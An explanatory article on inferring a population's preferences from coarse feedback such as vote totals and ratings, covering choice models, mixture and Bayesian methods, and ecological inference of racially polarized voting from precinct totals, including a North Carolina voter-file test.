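# Inferring a population's preferences from votes, ratings and other coarse feedback

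## What coarse feedback hides about a population

A preference distribution describes how many people in a population like each option, and how strongly. Nobody observes it directly, so anyone who wants it has to infer it from records such as vote totals, sales figures and average ratings. Political scientists do this to estimate how different groups voted, economists to predict what shoppers would buy at another price, and AI companies to decide which answers a chatbot should give. The difficulty in each case is that quite different populations can produce the same record.

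Feedback can be coarse in several ways. Aggregate feedback gives only totals or averages over many people. A polling station's count of 600 votes to 400, for example, doesn't show which voters chose which candidate. Feedback is censored when the recording method hides some preferences. If a bakery sells out of its 40 rye loaves by ten o'clock, the till shows 40 sales whether 41 customers wanted rye bread or 90 did. Sparse feedback has very few answers per person, item or subgroup, as on a hotel's review page where nearly every guest has left a single rating. An average star rating is usually aggregate, censored and sparse.

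### One share, three populations

Suppose 60% of the customers in a canteen pick dish A over dish B, and the manager keeps only this figure. Let $p$ be the probability that a given customer picks A on a given day. At least three kinds of crowd could produce this figure. In a wavering crowd, every customer has $p = 0.6$. In a divided crowd, 60% of customers always pick A and 40% never do. In a leaning crowd, half the customers have $p = 0.9$ and half have $p = 0.3$, which averages 0.6.

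The manager has good reason to care which crowd it is, because dropping dish B would matter little to the wavering crowd but would leave four in ten customers in the divided crowd without the lunch they always choose. The manager can't tell the crowds apart from the 60%, but can by watching the same customers choose a second time. If a customer's two choices are independent given her $p$, they match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For the leaning crowd, that is 0.82 in one half and 0.58 in the other, or 70% overall.

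| Crowd | Chance of picking A | Share for A | Two choices match | Variance of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 0.6 for everyone | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| Divided | 1 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 60% | 100% | 0.24 |
| Leaning | 0.9 for half, 0.3 for half | 60% | 70% | 0.09 |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) generalize this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* by comparing how often two people disagree with how often one person disagrees with herself. Two random customers pick different dishes 48% of the time in all three crowds. In the leaning crowd, a single customer asked twice picks different dishes 30% of the time. The 18-point gap is twice the variance of $p$. Their result implies that the gap equals twice the variance in any crowd, so asking the same customers again measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between them.

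Asking people the same question repeatedly doesn't distinguish those who have no preference, and choose at random when an interface demands a choice, from those whose taste fluctuates evenly between the two dishes. A "no preference" button separates the two groups. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule that used only single anonymous answers did little better than chance at deciding whether to average the disagreement away, tailor the product to different people, or ask more questions. With repeated answers and an option to abstain, the rule reliably chose the right response. They generated the data from their own model, so the simulations confirm the algebra but are not evidence about how real people answer repeated questions.

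Real people may well violate the independence condition. If customers remember yesterday's lunch and order it again out of habit, the matching rate rises, and a wavering crowd would look divided.

### What each further answer adds

The share for A is the mean of $p$ over the population, its first moment $m_1$. The second moment $m_2$ is the mean of $p^2$, and the matching rate equals $1 - 2m_1 + 2m_2$, so two answers per person reveal both. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, proved the general rule. If each person gives $t$ independent answers, and the analyst knows which answers belong together, then a large enough sample reveals the first $t$ moments of the distribution and nothing beyond them. The reason is short. The share of people who pick A exactly $k$ times out of $t$ is

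$$P(X = k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{t}{k} p^k (1-p)^{t-k}\right],$$

and the expression in brackets is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $t$, whose average depends only on the first $t$ moments.

So the matching rate of 70% does not identify the crowd in the canteen either. Take a fourth crowd in which 80% of customers pick A with probability 0.75 and the other 20% never do. Its mean is 0.6 and its second moment is 0.45, the same as for the leaning crowd, so two choices per customer cannot distinguish the two crowds, however many customers there are. A third choice from each customer would distinguish them, because 37.8% of the leaning crowd pick A three times running, against 33.75% of the fourth crowd.

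To estimate the $k$-th moment, Tian and colleagues take each person's $t$ answers, compute what fraction of the possible sets of $k$ answers are all A, and average over people. They then search for a distribution on a fine grid of values of $p$ whose moments are close to these estimates. They measure error as the average distance people's $p$ would have to shift to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. For the worst-case population, this error stays above $1/(4t)$ however many people answer, which is 0.125 with two answers each and about 0.03 with eight. With enough people, their method comes within a constant factor of this lower bound. A simpler method uses each person's observed share of A answers as their $p$, but its error falls only as $1/\sqrt{t}$. With two answers per person, it can only estimate $p$ as 0, 0.5 or 1.

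That floor is a worst case, and some data allow much better estimates. Suppose each person answers twice and each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time. The mean is then one half, and any real spread in $p$ would have produced more matching pairs, so nearly everyone must have $p$ close to one half. A matching rate of 100% is just as informative, because nearly everyone must then have $p$ close to 0 or 1. Intermediate rates are harder to interpret because many different distributions of $p$ can produce the same rate.

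Tian and colleagues also applied the method to politics. They assumed that each of 3,116 US counties had a fixed probability of voting Republican and that the eight presidential elections from 1976 to 2004 were independent draws from it. Treating elections as repeats in this way can hide change over time. The method counts only how many times a county voted Republican, so it doesn't distinguish a county that voted Democratic four times and then Republican four times from one that alternated, although the first changed its preference and the second is a toss-up.

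### Identifiability and sample size

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely under the model. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) distinguishes identification, which concerns what a researcher could conclude from an unlimited sample, from statistical inference, which concerns the generally weaker conclusions that a finite sample allows. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to apply, under which a property of the population is identifiable if any two populations that would give identical responses also match on that property. Two populations that differ in a property but produce the same data, like the canteen's crowds, are therefore enough to show that the property is not identifiable.

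More data of the same kind reduce the standard error of the share for A, from about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 customers to 0.05 points with a million. They don't narrow the possible range for the variance of $p$, which can lie anywhere from 0 to $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ in both cases.

How much a share hides depends on the share. If 98% pick A, the variance of $p$ can be at most $0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0196$, because few people can have a $p$ far below 0.98. Shares near one half allow the most variance, which is awkward because people most want to know what lies behind the total when a contest is close.

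### Models of choice

To get from answers to preferences an analyst needs some account of how preferences produce answers. In a random utility model a person attaches to option $i$ the utility $U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i$, a score plus a random part, and picks the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the model has simple formulas, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) survey in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. For a pair of options it becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

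$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}} = \sigma(u_i - u_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The log odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ equal the difference between their scores, so the canteen's 60% puts dish A's score about 0.41 above dish B's. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these odds unchanged, so analysts fix one score at zero or make the scores sum to zero. When developers train an AI assistant on people's choices between pairs of its answers, they usually fit a Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the data then also identify only differences between the answers' scores.

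For rankings of $k$ options the same assumptions give the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^{u}$:

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \cdots \succ k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_{\ell=j}^{k} e^{u_\ell}}.$$

If three dishes have weights 3, 2 and 1, the ranking in that order has probability $\frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$.

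The random part $\varepsilon$ can stand for a person's own wavering or for differences between people, and with one answer per person the formulas are the same either way. A Bradley-Terry score fitted to the canteen's single choices is 0.41 whether the crowd is wavering or divided. Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the choices, because Bradley-Terry scores always put the options in a single order, while a population's majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of the population ranks three dishes A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

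Dropping the formulas and allowing any distribution over rankings removes that conflict but sacrifices identifiability. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), Fishburn showed in 1998 that choice data generally don't determine the distribution over preferences. For example, suppose half the people in one population rank four options A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In another population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. For any menu made from these options, the share of people choosing each option is the same in both populations. The populations differ in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, which can't be inferred from the shares of single choices.

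Assumptions about structure can recover some of this information, even with one answer per person, provided the questions vary. In *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Tatli, Chen and Korlakai Vinayak (2024) study people who each have an ideal point, a preferred position on a scale, and always choose the nearer of two options. For example, if 30% of one sample prefer no sugar in their coffee to two spoonfuls, then 30% have an ideal below one spoonful. If 75% of another sample prefer two spoonfuls to four, then 75% have an ideal below three, so 45% must have an ideal between one and three. This requires answers without noise and tastes that vary along a single line. Tatli and colleagues found that in two or more dimensions, the distribution is in general not identifiable from single answers.

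Ge and colleagues assume that each voter's utility is linear in an option's features, of which there may be many, and that voters can be asked to compare options that differ in any direction. One comparison per voter then identifies the average taste, which is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. It does not identify the spread of tastes. If half the voters want the exact opposite of what the other half want, every comparison splits 50–50, whichever issue divides them. Two different comparisons per voter are enough to identify the full distribution of tastes.

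*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) starts from an earlier result that seems to contradict Ge and colleagues' result on average utility: with one comparison per user, the data may not reveal which option has the highest average utility, however many users there are. The two results rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues give every voter a taste vector of the same length, so nobody simply cares more than others about everything, and they tie a voter's utilities for all options to that vector. Aiyer and Shao require utilities to be bounded but don't restrict how they relate across people or options, and each person answers according to her own Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 60% of people favour A by 2 units of log odds and 40% favour B by 4. A wins about 54% of comparisons, yet B's average utility is higher by 0.4,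 because a single answer barely distinguishes a strong preference from a very strong one.

Repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task fix this, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. But even a few repeats can be hard to get. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

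### Mixtures and the EM algorithm

A common compromise between one score for everybody and an arbitrary distribution is the finite mixture model, in which each person belongs to one of $H$ unobserved types. Type $h$ makes up a share $\omega_h$ of the population and has its own parameters $\theta_h$. Since the analyst does not know anyone's type, the likelihood of the answers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ sums over the possibilities for each person:

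$$L(\omega, \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \omega_h \, P(x_i \mid \theta_h).$$

Here $P(x_i \mid \theta_h)$ can be a Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce probability, or the chance of a given number of A choices in the canteen.

The usual way to maximize this is expectation-maximization, or EM. It starts from a guess at the parameters and alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes, for each person, the probability of belonging to each type given her answers:

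$$r_{ih} = \frac{\omega_h P(x_i \mid \theta_h)}{\sum_{g} \omega_g P(x_i \mid \theta_g)}.$$

The maximization step then refits every type's parameters, counting person $i$ as a fraction $r_{ih}$ of a member of type $h$, and sets $\omega_h$ to the average of $r_{ih}$. In the leaning crowd with two choices per customer, 45% pick A twice, 30% pick one of each and 25% pick B twice. If the starting guess is that half the customers have $p = 0.8$ and half have $p = 0.4$, someone who picked A twice belongs to the A-leaning type with probability 0.8, someone who picked one of each with probability 0.4, and someone who picked B twice with probability 0.1. Refitting changes the types to $p = 0.83$ and $p = 0.36$, with shares of 50.5% and 49.5%. Further rounds never lower the likelihood.

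The EM loop stops at an answer even when the data fit several equally well. Two choices per customer give two moments, but a two-type mixture has three unknowns. EM stays where it started whether it begins at the true leaning crowd or at a crowd of 80% with $p = 0.75$ and 20% with $p = 0$, and the two have exactly the same likelihood. A researcher who ran the program once would see a definite pair of types and no warning that another pair fits equally well. Running it from several starting points is an easy way to check for this.

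The number of types need not be fixed in advance. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019), Korlakai Vinayak, Kong and colleagues maximize the likelihood over every possible distribution of $p$, a problem they trace to F. M. Lord's work on psychological test scores in the 1960s. When each person gives few answers relative to the size of the sample, the error of their estimate shrinks at the best possible rate, in proportion to $1/t$ in the sparsest cases. The best-fitting frequencies of zero, one, up to $t$ A answers are unique, though many distributions of $p$ may produce them. It is harder still to determine what is identifiable in mixtures of rankings, and Fang and colleagues call mixtures of Bradley-Terry models notoriously difficult to analyze.

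### Priors where the likelihood is flat

Bayesian analysis attaches probabilities to the unknowns themselves. The prior $p(\theta)$ expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data $y$, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

Suppose the manager gives each of the three original crowds a prior probability of one third. A thousand customers choose once each, and 600 pick A. This outcome is equally likely under all three crowds, so the posterior is still one third each. Then ten customers choose twice each, and seven of them pick the same dish both times. This rules out the divided crowd, since nobody in it ever switches. Based on the number of matches alone, the posterior is now about 66% for the leaning crowd and 34% for the wavering crowd.

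In practice, the likelihood is usually flat in only some of the parameters. The data determine one part, $\theta_1$, such as the mean of $p$, and the likelihood does not depend on another part, $\theta_2$, such as its variance. The data then leave the prior for $\theta_2$ given $\theta_1$ unchanged. Beliefs about $\theta_2$ can still change, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) points out. Learning that 98% pick A forces the variance to be small, although the likelihood does not distinguish between two variances that are both possible at that mean. The analyst cannot avoid committing to a prior by choosing one so flat that it does not integrate to one. If the conditional prior for $\theta_2$ is improper in this way, the posterior is improper too.

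*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that in some models a prior can make a parameter identifiable in the Bayesian sense even when the data alone do not identify it. Whether this helps or misleads depends on where the prior came from. A narrow posterior looks the same whether the data or the prior made it narrow. Refitting the model with a different, equally defensible prior will often reveal which it was.

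### Pooling

Most populations contain groups, and when data are sparse the analyst must decide how far one group's answers count as evidence about another. A case study for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, distinguishes three options for repeated yes/no data. Complete pooling gives every group the same value, no pooling estimates each group as if it were unrelated to the others, and partial pooling estimates from the data how similar the groups are. Suppose the canteen belongs to a chain where 60% of customers pick A overall, and a new branch has served four customers, all of whom picked A. The estimate for that branch is 100% with no pooling and 60% with complete pooling. Partial pooling gives an estimate in between, which is closer to 60% when the branch has served fewer customers or the other branches are more alike. Partial pooling models are called hierarchical because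 the groups' values come from a distribution whose parameters are also estimated.

Pooling adds information that the group's own data lack, and the quality of that information depends on whether the groups are alike in the relevant way. The cases that follow rely on three versions of the assumption that groups are alike.

One assumption is that groups behave alike. If a canteen serves both students and staff but records only that 60% of all customers pick dish A, the simplest estimate is 60% for each group. That estimate would be wrong if students made up three quarters of the customers and 80% of them picked A, because they would account for the whole 60% and no staff would have picked it.

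A weaker assumption is that the groups may differ, but each behaves the same in every setting. Students then pick A at the same rate in every branch, and staff have their own constant rate. We can work out both rates by comparing branches with many students to branches with few, even though no branch records who ordered what. The assumption fails if students who eat among staff order differently from students who eat among students. We can also compare across time instead of place, as with the counties that changed sides between 1976 and 2004.

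The remaining assumption is that people who answer resemble those who do not. Suppose the manager asks every customer which dish they prefer, 40% reply, and 60% of the replies favour A. If the customers who did not reply have similar preferences, about 60% of all customers prefer A. But the chance of replying may depend on the preference itself. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, and the replies alone cannot rule this out. The true share preferring A could be anywhere from 24%, if everyone who did not reply prefers B, to 84%, if they all prefer A. Surveying ten times as many customers would not narrow this range if the reply rate stayed the same.

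## How groups voted, estimated from precinct totals

After an election, officials publish how many votes each candidate received in each precinct, the area served by one polling place. The census or the voter register shows roughly what share of the precinct belongs to each group, such as Black and White residents. Because ballots are secret, no public record shows how each group voted, so researchers have to estimate it. The canteen manager who knew only the overall share for dish A had the same problem with students and staff. Statisticians call this task ecological inference, because the data describe areas instead of people. Assuming that a pattern among areas also holds among people can lead to an error called the ecological fallacy, which researchers have known about at least since W. S. Robinson's 1950 article on ecological correlations.

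American courts have relied heavily on such estimates. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids voting practices that give a racial minority less opportunity than other voters to elect the representatives it prefers. A legislature can do this by splitting a minority among several districts so that it is too small to win in any of them. In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Supreme Court required anyone challenging a map on these grounds to establish three preconditions, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026). The minority must be large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, it must be politically cohesive, and the White majority must usually defeat the minority's preferred candidate by voting as a bloc.

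The second and third preconditions are claims about how groups voted. Elmendorf, Quinn and Abrajano, in *Racially Polarized Voting*, call polarization the "linchpin question" in these cases. As *A novel method for showing racially polarized voting* (2021) explains, the census doesn't report on individual voters and most states don't record voters' race. Expert witnesses therefore have to estimate how groups voted from precinct totals.

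### What one precinct can show

Let $x$ be the first group's share of a precinct's voters and $T$ the candidate's share of the vote. If a fraction $b_1$ of the first group and $b_2$ of everyone else voted for the candidate, then

$$T = x\,b_1 + (1-x)\,b_2.$$

This accounting identity holds exactly, but it is one equation with two unknowns. It still rules out some answers, because neither $b_1$ nor $b_2$ can be below 0 or above 1. Solving for $b_1$ gives $b_1 = (T - (1-x)b_2)/x$. This is smallest when everyone in the second group voted for the candidate and largest when nobody in it did, so

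$$\max\left(0, \frac{T-(1-x)}{x}\right) \le b_1 \le \min\left(1, \frac{T}{x}\right).$$

In 1953, Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published a way to calculate bounds on a group's support for a candidate from precinct totals. Suppose the candidate won 50% of a precinct. If the group makes up 80% of the voters, its support lies between 37.5% and 62.5%. If it makes up 40%, the bounds are 0 and 100%, so the total alone doesn't narrow the range.

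The bounds exclude nothing when the group's share of the voters is no larger than the candidate's share of the vote and no larger than the opponents' share. A lopsided result is more informative. If the candidate won 90% of the precinct, at least 75% of a group making up 40% of it must have voted for her. Voting-rights cases often concern minorities in mixed areas, where the bounds tend to be wide.

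Under the identity, the group's support rate also determines the rate among the other voters. In the precinct where the group makes up 80% of voters, support of 62.5% in the group would mean no support among the others, and support of 37.5% would mean unanimous support among them. The possible pairs of rates form a straight line segment.

### Goodman's regression

To get a single number instead of a range, an analyst can compare precincts. In 1953 Leo Goodman described a regression that uses the identity in a different form:

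$$T = b_2 + (b_1 - b_2)\,x.$$

If each of two groups supports a candidate at the same rate in every precinct, plotting the candidate's vote share against the first group's share of voters, $x$, gives a straight line. The height of the line at $x = 0$ is the second group's support, and its height at $x = 1$ is the first group's. Suppose the candidate gets 38% where the first group makes up 20% of voters and 54% where it makes up 60%. The candidate's share rises 16 points when the group's share rises 40, so extending the line in both directions gives 30% support in the second group and 70% in the first. Real precincts scatter around the line, so least squares is used to find the best fit. The scatter doesn't bias the estimates as long as neither group's support systematically rises or falls with its share of voters.

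Now suppose that the two groups vote alike within every precinct, and that the candidate's support among both is $0.3 + 0.4x$. The totals in the two precincts are again 38% and 54%, and Goodman's regression again reports 70% against 30%, even though neighbours from different groups don't differ at all. If the precincts are equally large and $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first group's true support is

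$$\frac{\int_0^1 x(0.3+0.4x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 x\,dx} = \frac{0.15 + 0.133}{0.5} = 56.7\%,$$

and the second group's is 43.3%. The groups differ overall because more of the first group live in precincts where everybody likes the candidate. But the regression reports a gap of 40 points when the real one is 13.3.

Adding precincts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because two different electorates produce exactly the same totals. Averaging the Duncan-Davis bounds over all the precincts puts the first group's support between 35% and 85% and the second group's between 15% and 65%. These ranges include the levels of support in both electorates, but they don't show which group liked the candidate more.

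In the 1968 presidential election, George Wallace, a segregationist running as a third-party candidate, won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) plots his vote in each county against the Black share of the voting-age population. In South Carolina he did worse in counties with more Black residents, as one would expect. In North Carolina he did better in them, because White residents supported him more in areas with larger Black populations. A naive reading would be that Black voters there preferred him, but in a survey at the time, 0.3% of Black respondents who said they had voted in the former Confederate states had chosen Wallace.

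The plots also partly reflect turnout, because they show Wallace's votes as a share of all voting-age adults, only 54% of whom voted. An analyst who knows the makeup of a precinct's residents but not of its voters has to treat not voting as another choice. In this case, the naive reading of the plots would still be wrong after that correction.

### King's model and its extensions

Goodman's line can also give impossible estimates, such as 105% of a group supporting a candidate. Gary King's 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* combined the regression with the bounds. His model treats each precinct's pair of rates $(b_1, b_2)$ as a draw from a two-dimensional normal distribution, cut off so that both rates stay between 0 and 1. The analyst estimates the centre, spread and correlation of this distribution from all the precincts. Each precinct's total then restricts its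 pair to a line segment, and the estimate for that precinct comes from the distribution along that segment.

In the precinct where the first group makes up 80% of voters, the candidate got 50%. If the precincts as a whole suggest rates of 60% and 20%, the candidate should have received 52% there. If we assume that the two rates vary equally and independently from precinct to precinct, and ignore the cut-offs, the model lowers its estimates for this precinct to 57.6% and 19.4%, which reproduce the actual total. Most of the correction goes to the larger group because it contributes most of the votes. A different correlation between the rates would divide the correction differently, so the precinct estimates depend on the correlation the model assumes.

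This is a form of partial pooling, and it often makes estimates more accurate in small samples. The main difficulty remains, because King's basic model draws every precinct's rates from the same distribution. The model therefore assumes that, on average, the rates don't depend on the group's share of the precinct, which Kuriwaki and McCartan point out is the same assumption Goodman made.

Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate the danger with 20 simulated precincts in which the assumption holds and most contain few members of the first group. The group's true support was 50.8%. Goodman's method estimated 50.9%, and King's estimated 51.1%. They then added one precinct where the group made up 90% of voters and all of its members voted for the candidate. The true rate rose only to 53%, but Goodman's estimate was more than 40 points too high, and King's was little better. A single precinct at the far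 end of the line can tilt it, and the precincts there are often unusual in other ways.

When there are several groups and several parties, analysts mostly use Bayesian models of vote counts. Rosen, Jiang, King and Tanner proposed a popular one in 2001. It treats a precinct's votes as independent draws from one set of party probabilities, which is the average of the groups' rates of support for each party, weighted by the groups' shares of the precinct. Each group's rates have an independent Dirichlet prior, a distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. The model handles any number of groups, but it simplifies a lot by pooling their votes. Suppose a precinct's 500 White voters all choose the Republican and its 500 Black voters all choose the Democrat. The model treats each of the 1,000 votes as a fair coin toss, so the Democratic count would typically vary by about 16 votes either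 way, although the groups' behaviour fixes it at 500.

Greiner and Quinn's 2009 model gives each group its own count and lets the groups' rates be correlated. It describes divided precincts better, but it still depends on an assumption about how a group's behaviour relates to where its members live.

### Adjusting for where people live

The assumption becomes more believable if it only has to hold among similar precincts. Let $z$ stand for known features of a precinct, such as income, age and distance from a city, and let $N$ be the number of voters. Kuriwaki and McCartan state the condition as

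$$\mathbb{E}[b_k \mid z, x, N] = \mathbb{E}[b_k \mid z] \quad \text{for each group } k.$$

In words, among precincts with the same features, a group's average support must be unrelated to its share of the precinct and to the precinct's size. They call this coarsening at random. If it holds, the expected vote is still a straight line in $x$, but its ends can differ with $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid x, z] = f_1(z)\,x + f_2(z)\,(1-x).$$

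The analyst fits this equation, predicts each precinct's vote as if everyone in it belonged to the first group, and averages the predictions, weighting each precinct by how many of the group live there. The equation adjusts for income, but because of this weighting, the final estimate still includes any difference in voting that arises because one group is poorer.

Without such an adjustment, we have good reason to doubt that a group votes the same way everywhere. *The Geography of Racially Polarized Voting* (Kuriwaki, Ansolabehere and colleagues, 2024) combined large surveys with election and census data to study voting by race in every congressional district. National differences between racial groups explained 60% of the variation in district-level voting patterns. Much of the rest could come from people of the same race voting differently in different places.

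However, adjustment can remove most of the variation in $x$ needed to estimate the slope. In the Wallace example, one could compare only counties where similar shares of the population were enslaved in 1860. White voters' support for Wallace might well be unrelated to the Black share among such counties, but the 1860 figures predict the 1968 Black share so closely that $x$ would hardly vary among them. Estimates of how men and women vote have a simpler version of this problem, since nearly every precinct is about half women. Analysts also cannot confirm from the precinct totals that the features they include are enough.

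### A test against North Carolina's voter file

Researchers can rarely check their estimates against how each group actually voted. North Carolina's public voter file allows a similar check, because it lists each person's race, precinct and party registration, which is strongly correlated with vote choice. Kuriwaki and McCartan reduced the records of 5,145,661 people to totals for 2,465 precincts, estimated party registration by race from the totals, and checked the results against the individual records.

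They tried four methods. Goodman's regression, King's model and the count model by Rosen and colleagues used only the precincts' race and party data. The fourth method, seine, is a program they wrote themselves, and it also adjusted for education, income, age, population density and distance from a city or university. It fits flexible curves to these features and adds a second set of weights, so that errors in one part affect the estimates less if the other part is right. The table gives the percentage of each group registered with each party.

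| Group and party | Actual | seine | Goodman | Rosen | King |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Democratic | 19.5 | 17.6 | 17.5 | 17.8 | 13.8 |
| Black, Democratic | 73.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Hispanic, Democratic | 33.2 | 28.7 | 8.1 | 12.3 | 85.9 |
| White, Republican | 42.2 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 44.1 | 44.3 |
| Black, Republican | 2.8 | −4.1 | −1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Hispanic, Republican | 18.0 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 |

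Every method got the direction of the Black-White difference right but overestimated its size. The true gap in Democratic registration was 54 points, and the estimates ranged from 65.5 points with the count model to 72 with King's. Black residents were more often Democrats in heavily Black precincts than in mixed ones, and the heavily Black precincts influence the Black estimate most. Adjusting for precinct features hardly helped here, as seine estimated a gap of 66.6 points and Goodman's plain regression estimated 67.3. Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest that racial composition may vary too little among precincts at a similar distance from a city for the adjustment to help much.

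The estimates for Hispanic voters were much worse. Hispanic voters make up 5% of the file and no more than 27% of any precinct, so every method has to extrapolate far beyond the data. On Hispanic Democratic registration, Goodman's regression was off by 25 points in one direction and King's model by 53 in the other, while seine was off by less than five. On Hispanic Republicans, however, seine was further off than Goodman's regression. King's standard error for Hispanic Democrats was about one percentage point, so a reader who didn't know the true figure would have had little reason to doubt an estimate that was off by 53 points.

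The negative percentages of Black Republicans are a warning about the assumption. Small samples can produce impossible values by chance even when the assumption holds, but these estimates are about six and eight standard errors below zero, too far for chance to explain. King's model and the count model can't return a negative percentage, so their users don't get this warning.

Unlike the others, the count model was also sensitive to how parties were grouped. For the table, Kuriwaki and McCartan grouped registered Libertarians, 0.6% of the total, with people registered to no party. When they made Libertarians a separate category, the model's estimate of the Democratic share among Black registrants fell from 83.3% to 42.4%.

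An earlier comparison by de Benedictis-Kessner (2015), also on voter files, found smaller errors with King's model and the count model than with Goodman's regression. In North Carolina, the most accurate method depended on the group, so those results don't support a general ranking. They still support the conclusion that registration is polarized by race. Leaving out any one of the measured features would bias the estimated gap by less than 10 points, and Kuriwaki and McCartan couldn't think of an omitted feature strong enough to erase it.

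A second test used anonymous ballot records from 63 congressional districts in 2020 to check estimates of how Biden voters and Trump voters each voted for the House of Representatives. The methods tended to underestimate how many people split their votes between parties. In part of Wisconsin's 8th district, 16% of Biden voters chose the Republican House candidate. The regression line gave estimates of 9% for Biden voters and 102% for Trump voters. Voters were least likely to split their ballots in precincts where almost everyone chose the same presidential candidate as they did. This made the two groups look more different than they were, and the methods had exaggerated differences in the first test for much the same reason.

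### Assuming only a direction

*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this difficulty with weaker assumptions. Goodman's regression assumes that a group's support is exactly unrelated to its share of the precinct. The neighbourhood model, which Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1991, assumes that the groups vote exactly alike within each precinct, so it assigns everyone the precinct average. In the example with support of $0.3 + 0.4x$, the neighbourhood model gives the correct 56.7% and 43.3%. If the groups had voted 70% and 30% everywhere, it would have given the same figures, which would have been badly wrong.

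The gaps estimated by the two methods always have a fixed relation:

$$D_{\text{neighbourhood}} = \gamma\, D_{\text{Goodman}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the first group's share of the whole population and both quantities weight precincts by size. The factor $\gamma$ measures segregation. It is 0 if all precincts have the same mix and 1 if none is mixed. In the example it is one third, which is why the gaps were 13.3 and 40 points.

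Elzayn and colleagues have the researcher assume the direction of two differences, instead of assuming that either is exactly zero. If members of the first group tend to support the candidate more than their neighbours in the second group do, the true gap can't be smaller than the neighbourhood model's estimate. If people of either group tend to support the candidate more where the first group is larger, the true gap can't be larger than Goodman's estimate. In the example, the two assumptions together put the gap between 13.3 and 40 points. With only the first assumption, the upper limit has to come from the Duncan-Davis bounds, which allow a gap of up to 70 points.

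A researcher may assume only that the two tendencies point the same way, without specifying which way. Elzayn and colleagues call this contextual reinforcement. The assumption is enough to show which group has the higher rate, because the neighbourhood gap always has the same sign as Goodman's gap but is smaller. Reinforcement also implies that Goodman's regression overstates the difference, which fits the results for Black and White registration in North Carolina and for split ballots in 2020.

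Elzayn and colleagues applied their method to Covid-19 vaccination among Democrats and Republicans, using counties in place of precincts. If Republicans were more hesitant than Democrats in the same county, heavily Republican counties would probably also have had fewer mandates and weaker social pressure to get vaccinated. To check this, the researchers linked about a million people's health records to voter registrations. In this sample, Republicans were less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, and members of each party were less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties, as reinforcement requires. Because people with such records may not be typical, the researchers used them only to determine the direction of these differences, not their size.

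With that assumption, the county totals implied that between 61% and 81% of Democrats and between 33% and 56% of Republicans were vaccinated. The range for the difference between the parties was about 67% narrower than the Duncan-Davis range and, unlike it, excluded zero. It is still wide, which reflects the limits of what county totals can establish.

The assumption about direction can be wrong, as it was for the Wallace vote. Black North Carolinians were much less likely than their White neighbours to vote for him, while White voters were more likely to vote for him where more Black people lived. These tendencies ran in opposite directions, so a researcher who assumed contextual reinforcement would have concluded that Black voters favoured Wallace more than White voters did. Assuming only that Black voters liked him less than their White neighbours did would have given a wide range that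 contained the truth.

### What the courts now ask

An accurate estimate of how Black and White residents voted is no longer enough to meet the voting-behaviour requirements for a challenge under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. On 29 April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a congressional map on which Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black district after a federal judge found that its earlier map probably violated Section 2. The majority held that Section 2 hadn't required the second district, and it tightened all three of the *Gingles* preconditions. For the two that concern voting behaviour, challengers must now offer an analysis that "controls for party affiliation". The Louisiana evidence showed that Black and White voters consistently supported different candidates, but the Court found it insufficient because it did not separate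 race from party.

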